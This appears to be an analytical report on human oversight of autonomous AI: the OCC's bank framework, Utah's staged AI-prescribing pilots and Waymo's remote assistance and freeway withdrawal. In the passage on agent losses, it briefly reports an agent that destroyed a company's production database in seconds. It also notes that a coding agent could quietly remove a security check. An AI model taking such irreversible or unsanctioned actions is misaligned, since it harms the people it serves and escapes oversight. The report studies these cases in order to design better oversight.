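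Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors from the framework, in addition to consequences, human oversight and what the OCC calls the "transfer of agency" (the authority the bank has handed over). They include whether the bank can reverse a decision, the effect on customers, how sensitive the data is, how easily staff can explain the output, which permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it. A bank may assess these factors before deployment and again after any material change.

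A system can be low-risk on one factor and high-risk on another. The account agent is easy to explain and handles little personal data, while the drafting model may read thousands of customer files. If a bank averaged the factor scores, low-risk scores for the agent's simplicity could offset the danger of an irreversible transfer. Averaging caused a similar problem in version 0.5 of AIVSS, which rated a complete takeover of a computer as only medium. It would be safer to let the worst plausible consequence set a minimum tier and use the other factors only to move a system higher.

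### Tiers, oversight and monitoring

The OCC's document labels both its method for sorting systems into risk tiers and its tier definitions as illustrative, so banks can draw up their own. The table shows how a hypothetical bank might do this using the OCC's factors. The definitions in the table are not the OCC's.

| Tier | Use | Human oversight | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts internal memos | An employee edits each draft before using it | Staff check a sample every month |
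| Medium | Answers customers' questions about fees | A supervisor watches conversations and can take over | Alerts for complaints and unusual answers |
| High | Starts payments to new suppliers | An employee approves each payment | Live alerts, a daily check against invoices and a tested way to suspend the agent |

Tiers make a large collection of systems manageable, but they can also hide differences between systems in the same tier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated investments as low-risk, whether they were ordinary corporate debt or complex bundles of risky loans (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). A bank could make the same mistake by putting every payment agent in one tier, whether it can send $500 or $5 million.

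A bank can oversee an AI agent by putting a person in the loop or on the loop. The choice may depend on the consequences of the agent's actions, its autonomy, whether the actions are reversible and how many there are. A large number of actions can make individual review impractical even when the other factors favor it. If an agent makes 20,000 payments a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the bank needs about 167 hours of reviewing a day, or 21 full-time employees. It would have to score the payments and send only some to people, as the shop does with its refunds.

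A person on the loop must have both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". Many arrangements would fail this test. An instant payment reaches the other account within seconds, so a supervisor who sees it a minute later can stop the next payment but is too late to intervene in that one. The bank could delay payments above a certain amount by an hour to give the supervisor time to act, though some customers would complain.

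Under the framework, a bank may also document which data and systems an agent can use, which actions it can take, who or what can start it, and when it must stop or wait for a person. Examiners may treat broad permissions as part of the bank's exposure to cyberattack. Documenting these limits comes close to least privilege, but the limits restrict an agent only if someone also configures its credentials to match.

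Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, because an average alone can be misleading. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a month, with 100 errors of about $20 each. The next month it makes 99 such errors and one of $3 million. Its error rate is the same, so the bank would notice the difference only if it also tracked the size of the agent's largest errors.

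A bank may also test its plans for detecting failures in its more consequential or autonomous systems, suspending those systems and carrying on without them. These plans can include outside agents that reach the bank through its normal channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in and asks to move money. The bank can block that assistant's access but cannot switch it off.

### What the framework leaves to banks

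Nearly all of these measures are things a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use its framework to assess their own AI, and nothing in the framework is an enforceable standard. Banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. An agent sending money to the wrong account, for example, is an operational risk. Examiners should also consider a bank's size, so a small community bank with one customer-service agent should face a lighter review.

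This approach uses controls that banks already have and understand, such as not letting one person send 5 million dollars alone. Its drawback is that it sets no numerical limits or automatic consequences. A European provider that exceeds its fraud ceiling for two quarters has to authenticate more customers. But if an American bank's payment agent makes twice as many errors as last quarter, the framework does not itself require the bank to act, although other banking rules still apply and an examiner may object.

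The framework may influence banks more than its legal status implies. Morrison Foerster notes that it indicates what examiners may consider, so banks have reason to prepare answers. Its practical effect will depend on how examiners use it, which is not yet clear because there has been little time to observe.

It is also unclear whether the framework covers simple systems. The OCC states that it applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, since the OCC's guidance on models covers the rest. Yet the agent in the OCC's example follows fixed rules, so such an agent may fall under either document, depending on whether the bank emphasises its simple logic or its power to act. The emphasis on consequences suggests that its power to act should matter more.

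Most banks may not yet have many agents of this kind. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) describes a report from that spring in which the OCC found that banks were using generative and agentic AI mainly for productivity and customer experience. The OCC supported the banks' "measured approach" and wanted people to stay involved in the work.

### What carries over to AI agents

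The European payment rules give a provider more freedom when its results are good and take it away when they are bad. This would be an attractive way to govern AI agents, but it requires enough reliable results. Of the 111 billion card payments in 2024, providers recorded about 17 million as fraudulent. At that volume, a large provider can detect a small change in its fraud rate within a quarter.

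An agent's operator usually has far less evidence. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a quarter and none proves harmful, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate of harmful actions at 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 (the strictest ceiling for cards, applied here to the number of actions), the operator would need about 30,000 harmless actions in a row. It would also have to know that each one was harmless. Cardholders often report strange charges, but a coding agent could remove a security check without anyone noticing for months.

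Even payment data is imperfect. Providers classify 38% of the value of fraud in face-to-face card payments as "other", and the EBA and ECB suggest finding out what that category contains. But this uncertainty is about the type of fraud, while for many agent actions people would disagree about whether any harm had occurred.

The second difference is the size of the possible loss. A payment under the scoring exemption cannot exceed 500 euros, so even a badly wrong score costs little. Many agent actions have no such limit. mhsu2112 reports in *9 seconds* that an agent destroyed the production database of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, and that the company's latest backup on another platform was about three months old. A rule that withdraws permission after two bad quarters would act too late to prevent such a loss. The fraud formula would not work either, because it divides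 the value lost by the total value handled, and most commands have no monetary value.

Some agents resemble a payment system closely enough to use the same method. The shop's refund agent handles amounts of up to 1,000 dollars, and the shop eventually learns about many of its mistakes. The owners could let it pay refunds of up to 100 dollars on its own while wrong refunds stayed below 1% of the total value, and up to 250 dollars while they stayed below 0.5%. They would need to investigate a random sample of paid refunds, because undetected fraud would otherwise make the error rate look lower than it was.

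Other parts of the payment rules don't depend on fraud statistics. One exemption covers online payments of up to 30 euros, but only until the customer has spent 100 euros or made five such payments since the last strong authentication. The provider can use either limit. A similar counter would help with the shop's problem of ninety 10-dollar refunds that each look harmless. If one customer asked for all of them, the sixth request would go to an employee. The shop would also need a counter covering all the agent's refunds, in case ninety accounts asked for one each.

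The link between an approval and an exact payment is also worth copying for AI agents. If anyone changes the amount or payee after the customer approves, the code stops working. Similarly, an agent's permission to email a contract to one client could lapse if the agent changed the attachment. For a command that runs a script, the software would have to tie the approval to the script's contents, because an agent could otherwise get approval for a harmless file and edit it before running it.

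The OCC's approach is the better starting point for agents with unlimited possible losses or no reliable record of harm. A bank can see that an agent is able to send 5 million dollars, or that the payment could not be recovered, without knowing the agent's error rate. It can cap the amount first, then use the record of smaller payments to decide whether to raise the cap.

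## AI prescribing in Utah, where a doctor's approval is withdrawn in stages

Two companies are piloting AI prescribing in Utah. Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026, and Nolla Health's AI began issuing new prescriptions for acne in October. In each pilot, a physician approves every prescription at first, later reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them, and finally checks only a sample. The list of drugs the AI can prescribe stays the same throughout.

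### A sandbox made of legal exemptions

Utah's scheme is widely called a "sandbox", including in Banta's *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the scheme, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its agreements adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Like the EU's regulatory sandboxes, the scheme places no technical limits on a system.

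In Utah, only licensed people may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's terms. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The promise lasts 12 months, can be extended once, and holds only while Doctronic keeps to the terms.

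Patients keep their right to sue. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Both agreements state that the waiver is not an endorsement.

A state cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

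### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity to Doctronic and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The software checks the name on the label, then searches Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If her dose has changed, a doctor takes over.

Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change the treatment. Complex or contradictory cases go to a physician automatically, and the patient can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

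Nolla's AI makes a harder decision, because no doctor has already chosen the treatment. It uses structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face, and Nolla says it can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of listed drugs | New prescriptions and refills for topical acne treatments |
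| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, with daily reviews |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Some prescriptions each week |

### What the drug lists prevent

Nolla's AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and the pilot excludes children and severe acne. The wrong treatment will usually irritate the skin or not work, and a doctor who notices the next day can still correct it. These limits protect patients less against a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless while the real disease goes untreated.

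Doctronic's list is much longer, with almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants, hormones and drugs that prevent blood clots (Aaron and Robertson, 2026, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*). It excludes controlled substances, and therefore most of the drugs people might want to misuse or sell. But it includes the blood thinner apixaban. Renewing it for a patient who has started to bleed could be dangerous, and wrongly refusing it could leave another patient at risk of a stroke.

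A single error rate for the whole list would therefore hide how much the harm from a wrong renewal varies by drug. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for allergy tablets but far too high for apixaban.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the physician finds no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. Its true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is 0.97 to the 100th power, or just under 5%. Statisticians usually treat a result less likely than 5% as implausible, so 3% is roughly the highest error rate that fits the evidence.

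The general formula, where n is the number of error-free cases and p is the highest plausible error rate, is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is close to 3 ÷ n. The table applies the formula to the stages of both pilots, assuming one prescription per patient and no errors. The last column shows how many errors there could be in 20,000 later prescriptions.

| Error-free cases | Where the pilot would be | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 20,000 prescriptions |
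|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 3.0% | About 590 |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first stage | 1.2% | About 240 |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second stage | 0.6% | About 120 |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second stage | 0.24% | About 48 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be far lower. The scale is realistic for Doctronic, whose founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

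The evidence for any one drug is weaker. If 10 of Doctronic's first 250 patients take a blood thinner and the physician finds no errors among them, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, but *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a physician checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If those checks found no errors, the limit would fall to 1.2% for every class, including blood thinners.

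All these figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only half of them, finding no errors in 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate of about 6%. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion may well miss some errors because of automation bias or approval fatigue.

They also assume that the system and its patients stay the same. Doctronic proposes to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly update its guidelines, so the AI that treats the 5,000th patient may differ from the one the doctors checked. Early users may also be unusually healthy or unusually good at describing their symptoms.

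### What a sample can catch

In the final stage, the doctor's checks no longer protect most patients individually. If Doctronic's physicians review 5% of renewals, they will never see 95 of every 100 wrong ones. The sample is useful mainly for judging whether the whole system has become less reliable.

Suppose Nolla's physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and the true error rate is 2%. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98^50, or 36%, so each weekly sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Over four weeks, that chance rises to 98%. To reach 95% in a single week, the physician would have to check about 150 prescriptions.

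Rare errors take much longer to find. If 1 prescription in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a weekly sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one, so the physician would wait 20 weeks on average to see one. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 20 patients would have received a dangerous prescription by then.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to find dangerous errors. The companies could check more of the prescriptions most likely to cause harm, including every renewal of a blood thinner, and keep a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Doctronic plans a quarterly analysis of the cases its AI referred to a physician. That should show whether the AI refers too many patients, but not how many it should have referred and didn't.

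### The results so far

The main figures come from the companies. Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, a physician would disagree with about 4 of the first 100 prescriptions. With 4 disagreements in 100, the underlying disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%.

Two good dermatologists may choose different creams, so disagreement isn't always error. Before the first patient, somebody has to define what counts as an error, ideally by separating harmless differences of opinion from prescriptions that could hurt someone.

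Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations, in which the company's AI and the clinician agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the leading diagnosis in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and it tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, but the danger in a renewal is often a change that the patient hasn't noticed or doesn't mention.

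The monthly reports that Doctronic must send the state should provide better evidence. They include how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. Reviewing refusals matters because a patient who wrongly goes without a drug may come to more harm than one who gets an unnecessary month of it. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to health that it learns of, but a patient who has a stroke three months after a bad decision may never connect the two.

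People with a stake in the result do much of the checking. Doctronic's own physicians handle the cases its AI refers, and one of the physicians overseeing Nolla's pilot is the company's chief medical adviser. The state took a step to correct this in October by announcing outside evaluators together with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla's agreement also lets state-vetted auditors receive patient data without names.

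### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and argued that renewing a prescription needs a physician's judgement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

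State officials replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the system automatically refers cases to a physician when they need one. This protects against problems the AI can recognise, but not when it wrongly judges a case to be simple.

Pharmacists object more specifically that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). If the woman in the earlier example feels well but her blood pressure has risen, the AI may renew a dose that no longer works. A physician who later reads the same conversation would probably approve the renewal too. The agreement rate could then be perfect even though the decision was wrong, because neither the AI nor the physician knew her blood pressure. A reading at the pharmacy would catch the problem at little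 cost.

Access to the patient's full medical record would also help. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make such access a condition of the pilot, and compared its advantages with the information that prescribers across the United States routinely have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair because, as Doctronic notes, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and an AI that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than a busy doctor who clicks "approve".

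The state also argues that the pilot could improve access to care. Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told Fortune she hopes it will show where AI can responsibly lower costs and widen access in low-risk care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Without the AI, some patients may run out of tablets and go untreated. This is a good reason to try AI renewals, but it doesn't explain why the board heard about them so late or why the first list had to include blood thinners.

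### What should send the AI back a stage

Doctronic's agreement has no rule for returning to an earlier stage and no pass mark for moving to the next one. It lists measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but the stages change when the number of patients reaches 250 and then 1,250, whatever the results. Two of the measures added in the last stage, patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, concern convenience rather than safety.

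This is the reverse of the European payment rules, under which a provider's fraud rate determines how often it may skip a check. Under NIST's framework, each of these points would also include a decision on whether to proceed.

The state can require further safeguards, change the company's proposal in writing, or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. It could use these powers to bring back advance approval immediately. But nobody outside the office can tell what would make it do so, and ending a service that thousands of patients use would be a drastic response to a moderate rise in errors. Officials would find it easier to take a smaller step that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

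A rule that restores advance approval after errors has to allow for chance. Suppose the state considers an error rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% too high, and a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week. If a single error triggered the rule, an acceptable system would trigger it in 22% of weeks. Requiring three errors in four weeks, or 200 prescriptions, works better. A system with a 2% error rate would then trigger the rule in about 76% of four-week periods, and an acceptable one in about 8%.

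One serious injury that a competent doctor would have prevented should be enough, without any statistics, to require a doctor's approval for that drug again while staff investigate. A major change to the AI should restart the count, because the earlier cases tested a different system. A new kind of prescription should also restart it. Doctronic's founders hope to move on to new prescriptions such as antibiotics, and a good record on renewals would be little evidence that the AI can tell a bacterial infection from a viral one.

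The parties should agree on these rules before launch, particularly in Nolla's case. Nolla's agreement requires it to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and every party, including Nolla, must sign any amendment to that proposal.

On November 24, Utah published draft legislation for 2027 that defines "meaningful review" of clinical AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). To meet the definition, a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Only the first stage of each pilot would qualify. The draft would still allow systems to act before a provider's review under an approved written protocol, and it places systems that prescribe without meaningful review in a separate class. The state calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for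 comments, so it could still add a rule on when a doctor must resume approving each of an AI's prescriptions.

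## Waymo's driverless cars, where no person can approve each action

A doctor can take a minute over an acne prescription, but a car travelling at 65 miles an hour would cover about 145 metres if a person took five seconds to approve a lane change. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, therefore carries passengers without anyone approving the car's steering or braking.

The cars also make too many decisions for people to approve each one. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. If the cars needed approval just once every 100 metres, each staff member would have to approve about 90 decisions a minute.

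Waymo relies instead on limits on where and when the cars drive, remote staff who respond to queries from the cars, and fleet-wide monitoring.

### Limits on where and when the cars drive

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 system does all the driving and can stop safely by itself when something fails, but only in specific areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Waymo opens each setting separately. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists only five operating areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving before the pause: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami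 and Austin.

Like a technical sandbox, these limits reduce the possible harm without anyone judging each action. But they are easier to enforce for places than for conditions. Waymo can keep its cars out of a city by drawing a line on a map. If a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, the map may not show it, and the car has to recognise the closure from cones and signs.

### Who decides, the car or the remote worker

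Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car facing an unusual pattern of cones at a construction site may send a remote worker a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The worker can watch live video from the car's cameras, rewind it and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. They can then answer the question, direct the car to a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

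According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the car's software makes the driving decisions and can reject any suggestion from remote staff. It is designed to reject unsafe paths, and in one case it delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The software keeps driving after it sends staff a question, and it usually resolves the issue before they answer. Staff do not watch cars continuously and are not there to prevent collisions. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over.

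Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. A specially trained worker can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, to move it from a lane on a fast road to the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used the tool outside training.

This reverses the roles in the shop example, because here a person proposes and the software decides.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how much a remote worker's advice can still matter. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB, whose findings are preliminary, reported that five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

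The software could have rejected the answer, but it had little basis for doing so because it had requested help with a question it could not resolve. This is a general weakness of the arrangement. A car can easily refuse a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it is much less able to recognize a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Overseas staffing cannot explain this mistake, because the worker was in Michigan.

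In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the distinction between advising and driving, arguing that providing even one input can make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2, which requires human supervision, for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help. The distinction matters for legal responsibility, but for safety it would be more useful to know how often the cars ask for help and how often the answers are wrong. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

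### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the remote staff fell behind.

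KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars were stuck for at least two minutes during the December power outage in San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages, so some cars may have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

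The stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

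In January, Waymo told state regulators that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is compatible with the city's account, but the number of instances is a poor measure of harm, because a single 40-minute ambulance delay can result in a death.

### How a queue gets out of hand

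An example with invented numbers shows why the delays grew so quickly. If 20 people answer the cars' requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal evening, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. When the lights fail, 100 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute.

The queue grows by 60 requests a minute (100 − 40). After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes (600 ÷ 40). Each new car waits longer than the last, even though every person is working as fast as before.

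| Response | Cleared per minute | Arriving per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 80 | 100 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 40 | 50 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Both | 80 | 50 | 0 | Almost none |

The queue also lasts longer than the power outage. If power returns after ten minutes and requests fall back to 20 a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the 600 waiting requests.

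The example leaves out that cars on real streets often resolve their own questions, which shortens the queue, and that they can block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for CIS, Stanford's internet law centre, noticed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis and suggested that staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Staffing based on ordinary demand fails during a power cut because the outage gives many cars the same problem at once. When a hundred cars have unrelated problems, they rarely all request help in the same minute.

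Waiting is also not a safe default for a car. Holding a refund only delays a customer's money, but a car that gets no answer may stay where it is, possibly blocking a fire engine.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It has also revised its emergency procedures and says it has improved staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives could not say how many people it had added.

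Reducing the number of requests is probably more effective than hiring more people. In the example, keeping the queue from growing would take 50 people on duty instead of 20, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary evening.

But fewer requests also mean fewer checks. Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and it points out that the cars crossed those 7,000 junctions without incident. By the rule used for Utah's prescriptions, that record is consistent with an accident rate as high as about one in 2,300 crossings. A person confirmed some of the crossings, so the record does not show how well the cars would have done alone. Removing most of the confirmations still seems right, since a long queue of stationary cars was causing harm that night.

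Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should now require proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and damage phone networks all at once, so a fix designed for dark traffic lights would solve only part of the problem.

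Such proof would have to include a test under heavy load. A month before the power cut, Waymo (2025) announced that its remote assistance programme had passed an outside audit. The auditors checked training and daily operations against an industry guide, but a programme can do well on both and still have too few people to handle a surge in requests for help.

Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has required driverless car companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The requirement addresses the 53 minutes on hold, but reaching an operator does not guarantee that the car will move. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin in March, a police officer had to get into a stopped Waymo and drive it out of the way.

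### Withdrawal from the freeways

During the power cut, the cars stopped when people wanted them to move. On freeways, they kept going when they should have stayed out.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over at least 13 such cases (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). A recall of this kind can be a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

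On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that no car crashed. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the fullest account of these events.

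California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrections. When the order became public on November 17, Waymo was also pausing freeway rides in other states, where California has no authority. A software fault could affect a car in Phoenix as easily as one in Burlingame.

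Waymo then filed two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the update for hand signals had already gone out. The final fix for closed lanes was not ready on November 28, when *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways. There was no public sign of their return by early December.

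Here continuous monitoring led to the kind of disengagement that NIST's Manage 2.4 calls for, but only for passenger rides on freeways. Passengers could still ride on city streets, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

But the monitoring was slower than it looks. Cars were entering closed zones in May and continued to do so after the June recall. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the DMV's description of a recurring fault fits the record better. Millions of safe freeway miles would not change that assessment, because the relevant figure is the share of closures that the cars wrongly enter, which neither Waymo nor the DMV has published.

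The cars' return should depend on the same figure. The DMV wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has announced no pass mark or timetable. To show that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 closure in 100, Waymo would need its cars to handle about 300 varied closures in a row without a mistake. It could run these trials with test drivers or on a closed track, without putting road workers at risk.

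### The crash record

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo set out the basic method in a 2025 paper on an earlier 56.7 million miles. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with the rate of police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures to match the districts where the cars drove most, and raised them to allow for injuries nobody reported to the police.

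The result depends partly on these adjustments, and Waymo has an interest in a favorable one. But the adjustments would have to be very wrong to explain the whole gap. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Comparing robotaxis with the human average is more debatable, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars with poor brakes. An alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The average is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer overall, but it is a low standard for a professional driver.

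The record is also weaker evidence about deaths. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve only about three deaths. Even zero deaths over that distance would barely show that the cars were less deadly than average.

### Why a good average can hide a serious failure

Waymo's average could be correct and the DMV could still be right to bar the cars from freeways. Suppose human drivers have 300 injury crashes over a certain distance, only one of them in a freeway construction closure. Suppose also that driverless cars covering the same distance are ten times as dangerous in closures but far safer everywhere else.

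| Injury crashes (invented figures) | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In freeway closures | 1 | 10 |
| Everywhere else | 299 | 53 |
| Total | 300 | 63 |

The driverless cars have 79% fewer crashes overall, but road closures are so rare that a tenfold increase in danger there hardly changes that figure. The average would do little to reassure the road workers in those closures, who bear the extra risk while passengers and other road users get most of the benefit.

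An operator who tracked only injury crashes would have missed the car passing the school bus, the three cars driving into the closure on Route 101, and the delayed ambulance, because none of these incidents was a crash. Monitoring therefore has to count near-misses and obstructions too, and report results separately for unusual settings.

Unusual situations are more dangerous for a driverless fleet than for the same number of human drivers because the cars share software. When the traffic lights at a junction are out, some people drive badly, but others cope, and traffic usually keeps moving. A weakness in Waymo's software or staffing can affect hundreds of cars on the same evening.

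With Waymo's cars withdrawn from freeways, some passengers will take human-driven cars there instead. If Waymo's cars are much safer on freeways outside construction zones, the withdrawal could lead to more injuries than it prevents. We can't tell from the 82% figure, because most of the miles behind it probably come from city streets. Waymo has offered freeway rides in only a few areas and with long interruptions.
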